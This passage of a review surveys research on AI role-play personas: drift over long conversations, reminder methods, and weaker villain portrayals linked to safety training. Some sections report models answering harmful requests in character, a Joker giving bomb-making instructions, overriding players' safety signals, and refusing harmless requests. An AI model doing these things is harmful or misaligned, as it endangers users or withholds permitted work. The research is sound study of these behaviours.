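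The conflict doesn't arise with every opinion, though, because kind people have convictions too. For example, one of the agreeable personas is a therapist who helps victims of domestic abuse, and one of the opinions is that people who talk about their mental health at work are looking for attention. A therapist who agreed with that to be pleasant would be out of character. A test of agreeable personas would need to separate opinions that the character has no reason to dispute from those that go against the character's convictions.

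### Hold, yield or point out the mismatch

In *Deep Persona*, Dror, Elyoseph and colleagues (2026) favour keeping facts about the character fixed. Their prompts describe the character's inner world in full, and the model's replies must be consistent with it. Fixed rules also forbid the model to break character. Under that design, a persona should reject a user's claim about its past that contradicts the prompt. Koo and colleagues apply a similar standard to facts about the user, since their score rewards a model for relying on the system prompt's description of the user over what the user says.

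*The Narrative Continuity Test* supports deferring to what users say about themselves. It gives the example of a user with favism, an inherited condition in which some drugs can destroy red blood cells. The assistant suggests aspirin, the user explains that he can't take it, and the assistant then suggests an antibiotic with a similar risk. A good assistant would accept the correction and apply it to everything it recommends afterwards.

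A model can also give up a persona's belief without dropping the persona. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) found that models often retract a historical figure's mistaken belief when challenged, while still speaking as that figure.

*The Narrative Continuity Test* also argues that when a new request conflicts with an assistant's declared role, the assistant should say so and not comply silently. It presents this as a principle and does not test it. Koo and colleagues' figures can't show how often models already do this, because their judge counts a reply that questions the contradiction as adhering. Two very different replies to the user without cats therefore fall in the same category. Llama said "I highly doubt that", while Claude remarked on the change and wondered what had led to it.

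The best choice depends on whose fact it is and what a mistake would cost. The examples here are invented:

| What the user says | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
| The profile says that they love jazz, and they say that they hate it | Accept it |
| Their record lists a penicillin allergy, and they say that they have none | Point out the mismatch and check before suggesting a drug |
| They remind a character of a holiday together that never happened | Deny it in character |
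| They give a character a good argument against one of her opinions | Let her change her mind if the argument would persuade her |

Pointing out a mismatch clumsily can spoil a story. When the user denied liking the band Up, Claude replied that it had noticed "a slight discrepancy with the partner's previous statement", which sounds too formal for a story. The model can instead point out the mismatch in character. If a user reminds Marta, the bus driver, of their week in Lisbon, she can say that she has never been to Portugal and ask whether he is thinking of her sister.

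## How a persona fades over a long conversation

A persona can also fade when nobody disputes it. Suppose a school sets up a model as a Socratic tutor that asks questions and lets pupils find the answers. After an hour of homework, the tutor may start giving hints, then explanations, and finally solutions. Every answer may be correct, but the pupil no longer gets the kind of lesson the school wanted.

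In *Persistent Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) tested whether a persona fades over conversations of 102 rounds, where a round is one user message and one reply. These conversations were longer than 99.99 percent of those in WildChat, a collection of real chats with ChatGPT.

Seven models played eight fictional characters, including Gaston from *Beauty and the Beast*, the vampire Lestat and the spaceship computer HAL 9000. Six of the models were open-weight, with 4 to 49 billion parameters, and the seventh was Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model also held the same conversations without a persona, as a baseline.

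The study used two kinds of conversation. In persona-directed dialogues, the user interviewed the character, asking, for example, about their favourite book. In goal-oriented dialogues, the user asked for ordinary help, such as a shortbread recipe or a plan for a four-day trip to Lyon. These requests came from PRISM, a dataset of real conversations between people and language models. The user's messages were the same for every model and character, so drift in the user's messages could not explain a change in the replies.

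### Placing a conversation before a test

The researchers wanted to run standard tests at several points in each conversation. Each character faced more than 1,200 test questions, so holding a new 102-round conversation for each one would have taken over 120,000 replies. Instead, they used a method they call dialogue conditioning. They recorded a conversation once, cut it off at ten points, and placed each of the ten openings before every test question.

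For a conversation of t rounds and n openings, the cuts come after round

k(i) = ⌊i × t / (n − 1)⌋, for i = 0, 1, …, n − 1,

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. With t = 102 and n = 10, the openings contain 0, 11, 22, 34, 45, 56, 68, 79, 90 and 102 rounds. The first is an ordinary test without any conversation, and the last includes the whole dialogue.

The score after an opening h is the average over the test questions:

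M(f, p, h, D) = (1/|D|) × Σ s(f(p, h, x)).

Here f is the model, p is the persona, D is the set of test questions, x is one of those questions, and s scores a single reply. If D is a set of harmful requests and s is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, M is the share of requests the model refuses. The questions stay the same across the ten openings, so comparing M shows what the conversation changed.

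One odd reply early in a recorded conversation could affect every later test. To reduce this risk, the researchers recorded each conversation twice, with the user's messages in a different order each time.

### What faded, and how soon

An LLM judge rated the replies in the conversations for knowledge, style and staying in character. The other rows of the table come from dialogue conditioning.

| Measure | Interviews | Everyday tasks |
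|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, style and staying in character | Clearly worse only in the last rounds | Clearly worse from round 7, with no recovery |
| Personality scores | Move away from the character's and towards the baseline's | The same, and end up closer to the baseline's |
| Questions about the character's life or expertise | Answers get worse | Answers get worse by a similar amount |
| General instructions | Answers improve towards the baseline | Answers improve, then get worse |
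| Harmful requests | More refusals | More refusals |
| Harmless requests that sound harmful | More refusals | Fewer refusals |

Luz de Araujo and colleagues conclude that personas fade faster when the user wants help with tasks. The ratings within the conversations support this, but they are based on replies to different messages, and a request for a shortbread recipe gives Gaston less room to boast than a question about his proudest moment. When both kinds of conversation were followed by the same questions about the character, the difference was not significant. The personality scores did differ, and were closer to the baseline's after task-oriented conversations.

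Some messages in the task-oriented conversations also contradicted the persona. Users asked "Who made you?" and "What data can you access?", which make sense to ask an AI model but not a vampire. Some of the fading may therefore come from what users said rather than from the conversation's length.

The characters became more like the model without a persona. Luz de Araujo and colleagues compared the wording of the replies using software that finds combinations of words typical of one set of texts and rare in another. Without any preceding conversation, "Magnificent" was typical of Gemini's Gaston, while "As an AI" was typical of Gemini without a persona. Over the conversations, the characters used fewer of their own typical words and more of those typical of the model without a persona. By the end, the software found 41 percent fewer combinations that distinguished the characters from that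 model.

The profile was still in the input when the character faded. The longest conversations had 60,000 to 110,000 tokens, and the models' context windows, the maximum amount of text they can take in at once, held between 131,000 and a million. The fading could still reflect a more general weakness with long inputs, because the models also followed general instructions less well late in the task-oriented conversations, even without a persona.

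Larger models lost less fidelity to their personas. The researchers grouped the models into three sizes, and each step up in size reduced the loss by about 14 points out of 100. But Gemini 2.5 Flash and the largest open models still became significantly less faithful.

### Better answers from a weaker character

A fading persona made the models more useful in some respects. Models playing a character initially followed general instructions less well than the baseline, but in interviews this gap narrowed as the persona weakened. On IFBench, which tests whether models meet precise requirements such as using four different conjunctions, scores mostly fluctuated without a clear trend.

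The evidence on general instructions is weak. One of the researchers checked 50 of the judge's decisions and agreed with only 58 percent of them (kappa 0.12). Often both replies were correct or both were wrong, so the judge had little basis for choosing. The judge's instructions also told it to prefer the more faithful reply when two were equally accurate, which mixes faithfulness with accuracy when the study was trying to separate them.

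The safety results are more reliable, since the researcher and the judge agreed on 98 percent of refusals. At the start, characters answered more harmful requests than the baseline did. Gemma-3-27B, playing Lestat, first answered a question about causing pain but refused it after 102 rounds of interview. Characters also refused more harmless requests as interviews went on. The same model, playing a witch named Mary Sibley, gave advice at the start on staging a massacre for a television show but refused to help by the end.

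The refusal count may make the characters seem more dangerous early in the conversation than they were. It included only explicit refusals, so a joke or a digression in the character's voice counted as an answer. For example, when Gemma-3-4B was playing Michael Scott, the clueless manager from *The Office*, and someone asked how to snipe a politician, it talked about exposing the politician's failings, which isn't an explicit refusal but gives no help with an assassination.

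### The attention-decay hypothesis

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proposed the explanation that later studies of drift usually start from. They wrote 100 system prompts, some describing characters and others setting a language, a format or facts to remember. They then had two copies of Llama-2-70B talk to each other under different prompts, such as one to reply in French and another to be joyful.

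At each round, the researchers replaced the latest message with a test question and used a short program to score the reply from 0 to 1. For the French prompt, the score was the estimated probability that the reply was in French. Over 200 conversations, the scores fell significantly within eight rounds. The models also began to follow the other copy's instructions, much as the customer agents in *Echoing* began to talk like sellers. GPT-3.5 followed its prompt more consistently, but its score still fell by about 10 percent.

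Li and colleagues suspected that the models were paying less attention to the system prompt. A language model produces each token by drawing on all the earlier ones. An attention head, one of many components that do this in parallel, gives each earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The system prompt's share of the attention is the sum of the weights on its tokens:

π = α(1) + α(2) + … + α(s),

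where s is the number of tokens in the system prompt.

Li and colleagues tracked π, the share of attention that goes to the prompt, over 12 conversations in Llama-2-7B. It stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply and fell sharply from one turn to the next. They call this attention decay. If a head gave every token the same weight, π would instead shrink steadily as the conversation grew. A 200-token prompt would have 20 percent of the attention when the context reached 1,000 tokens and 5 percent when it reached 4,000.

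One explanation for the staircase comes from a simplified model that has attention but leaves out other parts of the network. A language model represents each token as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. In the simplified model, the tokens it generates stay within a narrow cone around the earlier ones. A user's text can widen the cone by adding tokens from outside it, and the system prompt then covers a smaller part of the cone.

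Li and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements show only that attention and obedience fall together. They measured drift in the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 but attention in the 7-billion-parameter version, and their attention graph shows a single attention head.

### Split-softmax

If too little attention is the problem, giving the prompt more should help. Li and colleagues do this with split-softmax, which changes the attention weights while the model is running and requires no training. For a token in the system prompt, the new weight is

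α′ = (π^k / π) × α,

and for any other token it is

α′ = ((1 − π^k) / (1 − π)) × α.

The prompt's share of attention goes from π to π^k, where k is a setting between 0 and 1. Everything else gets 1 − π^k, so the weights still add up to 1. At k = 1 nothing changes, and smaller values shift more attention to the prompt.

For example, if the system prompt has 4 percent of the attention and k = 0.5, its new share is the square root of 0.04, or 20 percent.

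| | Old weight | Multiplier | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole system prompt | 0.04 | 5 | 0.20 |
| Rest of the conversation | 0.96 | 0.833 | 0.80 |
| One word in the prompt | 0.01 | 5 | 0.05 |
| One word in the conversation | 0.12 | 0.833 | 0.10 |

The attention weights within the prompt keep their proportions, as do those within the conversation. The correction is stronger when the prompt's share of attention is smaller. With the same k, a share of 64 percent would rise only to 80 percent. But the formula sets no minimum, so the new share also falls towards zero if π does.

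Li and colleagues compared split-softmax with two alternatives. One repeats the system prompt before some of the user's messages. The other, classifier-free guidance, predicts the next word with and without the system prompt and exaggerates the difference. All three methods can make a model worse at other things, so the researchers chose settings that caused a similar loss on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

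Split-softmax kept the model at least as close to its prompt as the alternatives did for the same loss. Its advantage came early in the conversation, and repeating the prompt worked better in later rounds. Classifier-free guidance helped a lot in the first round but much less afterwards. The comparison used only five system prompts, one of each kind.

The success of split-softmax doesn't prove that attention decay causes drift, because increasing attention to the prompt could strengthen a persona even if something else had weakened it.

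### What later work found

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) reviews several follow-ups. Robinette and colleagues (2026) found that models of several designs followed instructions less well as conversations grew longer, and they built a version of attention that handles instructions separately. Patel and colleagues (2026) argue that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, cannot increase their focus on what matters as distractions accumulate. Dongre and colleagues (2025) found that drift can level off and that reminders reduce it.

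Length is probably not the whole explanation. Luz de Araujo and colleagues compared interviews and task-oriented conversations with the same number of tokens, and the differences between them remained. A weaker system prompt also doesn't explain why Gaston turns into a polite assistant rather than a different hunter.

Ordinary tasks wear away an assigned character but tend to keep the default one in place, and training may explain why. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* relays the argument that, when no human is taking part, a model's character settles into the mode that training reinforced most. For most models, this is probably the helpful assistant, and an ordinary task such as a recipe request resembles the examples used to train that character. Lu and colleagues found only slight drift from the assistant persona in coding and writing conversations, and more in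 therapy-like and philosophical ones, although *ContextEcho* (2026) found substantial drift in some models during long coding sessions.

### When to remind a model, and of what

Most developers can't change the attention weights of a commercial model, but they can add reminders to the conversation. Leins and colleagues compared ways of adding them. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B each played a student with high or moderate ADHD symptoms who tells a friend about the school day. DeepSeek played the friend. Each conversation had 28 messages, half of them from the student.

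After every four messages, four LLM judges rated the student from 0 to 3 on each of 18 symptoms, such as being easily distracted, so the maximum score was 54. The judges received only the latest four messages, not the profile.

The researchers tried three kinds of reminder:

- **The whole profile:** The model receives its complete description again.
- **A short pointer:** Two fixed sentences tell the model to remember the persona in its system prompt and to let it show naturally.
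- **A specific correction:** Another model compares the latest ratings with the first ones and writes two to four sentences about what the student should show more or less of.

Each reminder applied only to the student's next reply and then disappeared from the conversation. On the fixed schedule, the model received a reminder after the second, fourth and sixth ratings. On the adaptive schedule, it received one, starting with the second rating, whenever the score had moved about 4.3 points from its first value. Leins and colleagues tested the specific correction only on the adaptive schedule.

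Each method had 200 conversations, for a total of 1,200. The last two columns cover only the period after the second rating, when reminders could begin to work.

| Method | First score | Last score | Change per rating | Reduction in decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 27.5 | 7.6 | −2.39 | |
| Pointer, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | −1.86 | 22% |
| Pointer, adaptive | 26.6 | 10.6 | −1.74 | 27% |
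| Whole profile, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | −1.56 | 35% |
| Whole profile, adaptive | 26.2 | 12.9 | −1.47 | 38% |
| Specific correction, adaptive | 26.6 | 18.9 | −0.32 | 87% |

Every method slowed the decline, but none stopped it. Repeating the whole profile worked better than pointing to it, by 0.28 points per rating. The advantage was similar for both levels of symptoms, though it was not significant for either level alone.

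Waiting for drift before sending a reminder (the adaptive schedule) had no clear benefit over sending reminders on a fixed schedule. The schedules differed by 0.11 points per rating, which could easily be chance. The adaptive schedule also sent more reminders, with a median of four whole profiles or five pointers per conversation, compared with three on the fixed schedule. Without reminders, the score fell by about 8 points between the first two ratings, nearly twice the drop that triggered a reminder. The adaptive schedule often reminded the model at nearly every opportunity.

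The early fall also makes the 87 percent figure look better than the overall result. With specific corrections, the score fell by 7.7 points over the whole conversation, about 61 percent less than the 19.9-point fall without reminders. Most of the remaining loss came before the first correction. A first reminder after four messages might therefore help more than a better-written one after eight, but Leins and colleagues did not test that.

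The effect of a reminder also wore off quickly. On the fixed schedule, the score rose by an average of 0.8 points between ratings when the model had just received the whole profile, and fell by 5.2 when it hadn't. The second figure includes the steep fall at the start, so it somewhat exaggerates the contrast.

The specific corrections have another advantage that may not carry over to real use. The correcting model was given scores for the same 18 symptoms that the judges used to measure success, so it could tell the student exactly what would raise the score. Its target was also the student's behaviour in the first four messages rather than the profile itself, so it would also have preserved a poor portrayal.

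A symptom score can fall even when the model stays in character. A student who has already described losing his homework has less reason to mention it again, and the judges couldn't see the earlier mention. Some of the decline in every row may come from the conversation moving on.

### Why characters in simulated stories held steady

The steady characters in *ANIMASK* seem to contradict these results. With an explicit profile, their average scores ended within five points of where they began, whereas GPT-5.5's trait scores fell by 13 points without one.

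| | Hundred-round dialogues | School-day chats | Simulated stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 102 rounds | 14 rounds | Median of 18 rounds, each with several actions |
| Place of the profile | Before the conversation | Before the conversation, sometimes with reminders | After the history, in every prompt |
| What the model does | Answers interviews or everyday requests | Chats about school | Acts and speaks in a story |
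| How researchers measure fidelity | Ratings of ordinary replies, plus test questions | Ratings of ordinary replies | Interview questions based on the profile |
| Result | Decline | Decline | No typical decline |

Better models can't explain the difference, because GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash were used in both the stories and the school-day chats, and their personas faded in the chats. The number of rounds is not enough to explain it either, because the chats were shorter than the typical story.

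The amount of text may matter more when comparing the stories with the hundred-round dialogues. The input reached tens of thousands of tokens by the end of those dialogues, while the average call in the stories had about 3,500 to 6,300 tokens of input, counting calls for both the characters and the surrounding world. The characters in the stories also had fewer distractions, such as unrelated requests for recipes.

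The tests also differ. *ANIMASK* interviewed the characters with questions that point the model straight to its profile, such as what mattered most to them and what they would never do. Leins and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models kept describing their persona correctly when asked but showed less and less of it in free conversation. *ANIMASK* also scores leniently, since its judge mainly subtracts points for contradictions. A bland answer in a story interview might therefore lose no points, while a student who stops fidgeting would lose points in the school-day chats.

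Direct questions can't explain everything, however. Luz de Araujo and colleagues also asked direct questions about the characters' lives and personalities, and those answers got worse. The scoring in *ANIMASK* can also detect a missing persona, since GPT-5.5 averaged 79 for traits without the profile and 96 with it.

The position of the profile seems to deserve the most attention from developers, because it is easy to change. The hundred-round dialogues put the profile at the start, so by the end up to 110,000 tokens separated it from the reply. *ANIMASK* rebuilds the prompt for every action and puts the full profile after the history. This keeps the profile close to the reply, much like a whole-profile reminder before every reply. Each prompt contains the profile only once, so copies don't fill the context window as the repeated system prompts did in Li and colleagues' experiment.

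The results on reminders fit this explanation, but none of these studies changed only the profile's position. A direct test would repeat the hundred-round task conversations with the profile moved from the beginning to just before the latest message. If Gaston still turned into an assistant, the kind of conversation or the way of measuring would be the more likely explanation.

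## Villains and the model's own training

A villain role conflicts with a model's assistant habits from the first line, while the Socratic tutor slid back into those habits only after an hour. Developers train models to be honest and harmless, but a character profile may describe a liar who enjoys hurting people, so the role conflicts with the training even if the user plays along perfectly.

### Eight hundred characters on a moral scale

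*Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models play bad characters worse than good ones. Its benchmark, Moral RolePlay, takes its scenes from CoSER, a dataset based on novels. Gemini 2.5 Pro assigned every character one of four moral levels, along with traits from a list of 77, such as loyal or manipulative. Villains made up only 2.6 percent of the 54,591 portrayals, so the researchers built a test set with 200 characters from each level.

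| Level | Characters | Share of all portrayals | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moral paragons, who are virtuous and selfless | 23.6% | 3.21 |
| 2 | Flawed but good people, who mean well | 46.3% | 3.14 |
| 3 | Egoists, who put their own interests first | 27.5% | 2.71 |
| 4 | Villains, who set out to do harm | 2.6% | 2.62 |

Jean Valjean, deciding whether to confess and save an innocent man, is a paragon. Joffrey Baratheon, a sadistic young king facing a hungry crowd, is a villain. The prompt told the model that it was an expert actor and gave it the character's profile and the scene. An LLM judge then listed every inconsistency with the character's traits and deducted between 1 and 5 points for each. The score is

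score = 5 + 0.15 × turns − 0.5 × total deductions − 0.1 × largest deduction.

A character with six speaking turns and deductions of 3 and 2 gets 5 + 0.9 − 2.5 − 0.3, or 3.1.

Characters get a bonus for each turn because those with longer parts have more chances to slip out of character. But four extra turns add 0.6 points, about as much as the gap between paragons and villains, so the comparison is only fair if characters at each level have about the same number of turns.

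Most of the drop in scores came between flawed but good people and egoists. Villains scored only 0.09 points below egoists, so the models seem to have more trouble with selfishness than with the malice that villains add. The pattern was the same whether the prompt told the model it was the character or was playing the character. Reasoning before the reply didn't help. In seven models that can run with or without reasoning, villains averaged 2.57 with it and 2.59 without.

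In the paper's first version, *Too Good to be Bad* (2025), the negative traits with the highest average penalties among villains were hypocritical (3.55), deceitful (3.54) and selfish (3.52). Cruel was lower, at 3.33. Yi and colleagues conclude that models struggle most with traits that contradict their training in honesty and helpfulness.

The figures fit that explanation only loosely. Loyal villains had an average penalty of 3.74, higher than the average for any of those traits, and even loyal paragons had 3.43. Kate in *East of Eden* and Lilith in *City of Glass* are both listed as malicious, cruel, selfish and manipulative, yet Kate's penalty was 3.70 and Lilith's was 1.89. Much of the difficulty must come from something other than the listed traits.

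In one example, Maeve, a cunning fairy queen, wants to get into the tower of Erawan, a paranoid king. In the novel, she tries to seduce him by changing her shape. When Claude Opus 4.1 played the scene, the characters were hostile enough but no longer schemed. Maeve called Erawan an "arrogant fool" and he threatened to send her back in pieces. The judge deducted 16 points, compared with 8 for GLM-4.6, which wrote a tense exchange of hints and probing questions.

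### General ability and safety training

A model's general ability barely predicts how well it plays villains. Yi and colleagues compared villain scores with scores from Arena, a leaderboard based on people's preferences between chatbots. GLM-4.6 came first as a villain but tenth on Arena, while Claude Opus 4.1 with reasoning shared first place on Arena and came fourteenth as a villain. Across all 18 models and variants in their table, the rank correlation between the two scores works out at about −0.02.

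The researchers also argue that villain role-play suffers most in the models with the most safety training, citing the Claude models' low rankings. This claim is weaker, because they judge safety training by reputation rather than measuring it. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Max played villains worst. A villain score also partly reflects how well a model plays any character. The Claude models scored 0.64 to 0.81 points lower on villains than on paragons, somewhat more than the average drop of 0.59, but Grok 4 Fast dropped by 0.72 to 0.75.

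Models differ widely in how often they act on a role's values. In *RoleCDE*, Lai, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models nearly 24,000 dilemmas, each with one option that served the role's values and one that followed ordinary ethics. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the role's option 13 percent of the time, GPT-5.1 25 percent and GPT-4.1 59 percent. Twelve of the 17 models chose it less than half the time. Successive models from one company could also differ greatly. DeepSeek-V3 chose the role's option 51 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-V3.2 chose it 23 percent of the time.

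Choosing the ethical option doesn't always mean the model is playing its role badly, though. In one scenario, a trade compliance officer must decide whether to report a minor violation and delay an urgent shipment. GPT-4o wrote the role's values specifically to oppose the ethical ones, but reporting violations is a compliance officer's job, so a model that reports it may be playing the officer well.

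### Changing only the motives

A difference in how models play Valjean and Joffrey could have many explanations. Villains may have more complicated plans, appear in harder scenes or be rarer in the training data. In *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by rewriting the characters.

The study used 211 character profiles, each divided into 28 fields such as speech, relationships and goals. GPT-4o rated each profile's morality from 1 to 10 and classed 106 characters as moral and 105 as immoral. Five open-weight models then played the characters in two tests. In PersonaGym, the models answer single interview questions, and each answer is scored from 1 to 5. In the other test, which uses CoSER's method, three characters act out a scene over 18 turns. Immoral characters scored lower with every model, by 0.20 to 0.35 points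 in interviews and by 5.9 to 9.2 points in scenes. The models' overall averages in scenes ranged from about 22 to 40.

A language model rewrote profiles to reverse the character's morality while keeping the profile's length, detail and writing style. In a narrower version, it changed only the character's motivations and kept the name, personality, relationships and abilities the same.

| Model and test | Moral character | Same character, immoral motives | Immoral character | Same character, moral motives |
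|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, interviews | 4.80 | 4.36 | 4.47 | 4.60 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, interviews | 4.68 | 4.54 | 4.39 | 4.72 |
| Qwen3-235B, scenes | 38.1 | 25.9 | 29.7 | 32.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, scenes | 44.8 | 29.3 | 35.6 | 37.4 |

Immoral motives lowered the score in every row, and moral motives raised it. This is much stronger evidence than a comparison of different characters, because fame, personality and way of talking are the same before and after the edit. The change in score must come from the new motives or from how they fit the rest of the profile.

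The fit does seem to matter. In scenes, immoral motives cost 12 to 16 points, while moral ones gained only about 2. A kind, patient character who suddenly wants to run a criminal empire is hard to play convincingly, and so is a sadist with noble goals. If the mismatch does equal damage in both directions, it lowers both edited scores, and the effect of morality is half the difference between the two changes:

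Qwen3-235B: (12.17 + 2.37) / 2 = 7.3

DeepSeek-V3.2: (15.53 + 1.79) / 2 = 8.7

The mismatch would then account for another 4.9 and 6.9 points. The assumption is crude, but the estimates for morality are close to the original gaps of 8.4 and 9.2 points between moral and immoral characters.

The judge could still be the problem, because GPT-4o has had safety training of its own and might mark down a well-played villain. PersonaGym also includes a score for controlling toxicity, and a convincing foul-mouthed character could do badly on it. But the scene test has no such score, and human raters there also gave Qwen3-8B higher marks for scenes with mostly moral characters (3.19 on a five-point scale) than for scenes with mostly immoral ones (2.69). Only one person rated each sample, so these figures are rough.

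### What preference training changed

Jun and colleagues compared versions of OLMo-3.1-32B saved at different stages of training to find out where the gap arises. The first had been trained on example conversations. The second had also gone through preference training, which teaches the model to favour the better of two replies.

Preference training raised fidelity to moral characters slightly, from 15.9 to 16.7, and cut fidelity to immoral ones from 13.4 to 7.0. The overall score for immoral characters still rose because the stories improved. After a later stage of training on tasks such as maths and coding, fidelity to immoral characters was 7.6.

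This comparison is better evidence that training causes the problem than any ranking of companies, because the model is the same apart from the added training. But it covers only one model family, and villains already scored somewhat lower before the preference training.

The researchers' remedy, Field-Aware Contrastive Decoding, requires no retraining. It compares the model's predictions under the full profile with its predictions under a copy that lacks the immoral fields, and amplifies the difference. For Professor Moriarty, the copy omits his goal of controlling London's underworld but keeps his exceptional self-control. Human ratings of immoral characters rose from 2.69 to 3.25 with Qwen3-8B, but only from 3.39 to 3.47 with Mistral-Small. Ratings of moral characters also rose, so the gap between the two groups narrowed by less than these increases.

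### Famous characters and invented ones

Jun and colleagues found that models did little or no better with characters they had read about than with new ones. The study compared 109 characters from well-known films and series with 102 that the researchers had invented. In interviews, the famous characters scored at most 0.07 points higher. In scenes, the invented characters scored higher with all five models, but the difference was significant only for DeepSeek-V3.2.

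They also swapped personal details, such as identity, between famous and invented profiles. Scores changed by less than 0.2 points in interviews and by about 1 point or less in scenes.

The paper's first version, *Fame Fades, Nature Remains*, gave fame a larger role. It concluded that knowledge from training gives famous characters an initial advantage that disappears in longer interactions, where that knowledge may even do harm. The revised version keeps the analysis by interaction length but describes fame's overall effect as negligible.

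The first version also sorted individual profile fields into positive and negative ones. A character's extraversion made little difference to most models' scores, but a negative entry under morality or close relationships lowered them more consistently. A role-play benchmark that relies on personality questionnaires could therefore miss the villain problem almost entirely. In both versions, a character's values affected scores more than its fame did.

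### What the character decides and what the model decides

A reply that fits the persona may be what the model would have written anyway. To test this, *ANIMASK* stopped 40 stories at 50 to 70 percent of their length and had six models play the characters from there. At each of 3,846 decisions, it ran the model again without the persona, removing the character's traits and goals but keeping its name, location, factual memories and the story so far.

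A judge placed each action on a five-step scale: yield, hold, press, oppose and cross. "Cross" means crossing a line through force, threats, theft or deception. The judge also read the profile and the situation, without seeing the real action, and chose the one step or two adjacent steps that suited the character. If the model's action without the persona falls outside that range, the persona conflicts with the model's default.

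The table covers the 2,824 decisions by characters who passed the interview checks.

| Model | Default already fits the persona | Persona decides when they differ | Line crossed when the persona calls for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 74% | 65% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73% | 59% | 79% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81% | 36% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 74% | 68% | 84% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 72% | 54% | 79% |
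| Qwen3.7-Plus | 74% | 60% | 87% |

About three quarters of the time, the model's default action already fitted the persona, so a high fidelity score may be weak evidence of the persona's influence. Where the two differed, five models followed the persona in 54 to 68 percent of cases, and Gemini did so in 36 percent.

Fading can't easily explain the rest, because the characters' interview scores stayed flat throughout the stories. Isolde Varne, a character who puts her own supremacy above any moral restraint, affirmed this at every interview and scored 100 for traits. But she backed down at a decision where her profile called for force, and the model without her persona did the same. Across all characters, the interview score for traits did not predict how often the persona changed an action.

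According to *ANIMASK*, the model sets a ceiling on how far a character will go. When the profile called for crossing a line, the action was weaker 20 percent of the time. But "cross" is the top of the scale, so any miss there has to be weaker. A fuller comparison, with the last column worked out from the other two, looks less like a ceiling:

| Step the persona calls for | Action matches | Weaker | Stronger |
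|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | 67% | 0% | 33% |
| Hold | 69% | 3% | 28% |
| Press | 86% | 3% | 11% |
| Oppose | 85% | 8% | 7% |
| Cross | 80% | 20% | 0% |

It was more common for characters to push too hard when they should have yielded or held back than to hold back when they should have crossed a line. Much of this could be a drift towards "press", by far the most common call, just as extreme personalities became more average in *PTCBENCH*. Even so, GPT-5.5 was noticeably more reluctant to cross lines than the other models.

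The story endings give better support for caution. In 39 of the 40 originals, the author resolved the central conflict. Only 7 of the 240 replays ended with a goal achieved, and the most common ending was a standstill. In one script, a secretary accepts a deal that will save her cousin, but in all six models' replays she neither accepted nor refused it.

Some of that may come from the other models that ran the story world, which the researchers never swapped. The removal test probably understates the persona's influence, because the persona had already shaped the earlier events. For example, if a schemer has already stolen the letters, a model without her persona still has to deal with the theft.

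### Weak villains as a defect or a price

Whether this needs fixing depends on what the villain is for. Novelists and game designers need antagonists who can lie well, and Maeve is no use to them if she only shouts. Researchers who use these models to simulate negotiations or political disputes could conclude that people are more patient and less selfish than they are. Yi and colleagues mention the social sciences as one field that would suffer.

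The case for accepting weaker villains is that models have become less safe as they got better at playing them. In *The Rise of Darkness*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-8B on role-play data with between 0 and 50 percent villain dialogue. As the share rose, the model got better at reproducing characters' knowledge and style but did worse on multiple-choice safety questions about offensiveness and bias. In one of their examples, a model playing the Joker gives bomb-making instructions that are part of the plot but work just as well outside the story.

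Training a model to play characters who aren't villains can also make it less safe. *Beware of Your Po!* (2025) fine-tuned separate models for 95 characters. The models' average role-play score rose from 19.6 to 27.3, while their safety score on a set of harmful requests fell from 98.5 to 74.8. The drop in safety varied with the character's traits. These models were small or older, and the results are about training on role-play, so they don't show that a well-trained model becomes unsafe whenever a prompt asks it to play a villain.

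The two sides are often talking about different things. A model can refuse to explain how to build a bomb and still play a frightening Joker, since the audience doesn't need working instructions. Claude's version of Maeve replaced her cunning with insults and threats. That kind of weakness looks like a defect, because it made the scene worse without making anyone safer.

Manipulation is harder to settle, because the skill that makes Maeve convincing could also work on a real person. Nobody is hurt if she deceives Erawan, but a companion character who uses guilt to stop a lonely user from logging off is manipulating someone outside the story. In such cases, it may be worth keeping some of the model's reluctance to play deceitful characters, even if it makes the portrayal less faithful.

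A model playing a villain also has to recognize when the player wants it to stop. In *RoleFUZZER*, Ghate, Saxon and colleagues (2026) gave a game antagonist four rules: stay menacing, stay in character, match the intensity of the genre and respect the player's safety signals. They searched for realistic player behaviour that would make three models break these rules, using 240 conversations with each model. The two open-weight models, Qwen3-32B and Gemma-4-31B, overrode the player's safety signals, while Claude Haiku 4.5 broke character instead. A test that measured only fidelity to the character would penalize only Claude, even though its mistake is better for a player who wants the scene to stop.

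## Historical figures and beliefs the model knows to be false

Playing a historical figure can require a model to contradict facts it learned in training. A model playing Charles Darwin in 1882 will deny any knowledge of DNA and explain that light travels through the aether, an invisible substance that physicists of the time believed filled space, although it learned that DNA exists and the aether doesn't. The model may still treat these facts as true while it writes Darwin's lines, or playing Darwin may change what it treats as true, and its answers would look the same either way.

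*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* tries to distinguish between a model believing a claim and only saying it in character. The researchers use "belief" as shorthand for two things they can measure: whether a model stands by a claim and reasons from it, and how the model represents the claim internally. They don't claim that a model literally believes anything.

### Claims that Darwin would have accepted

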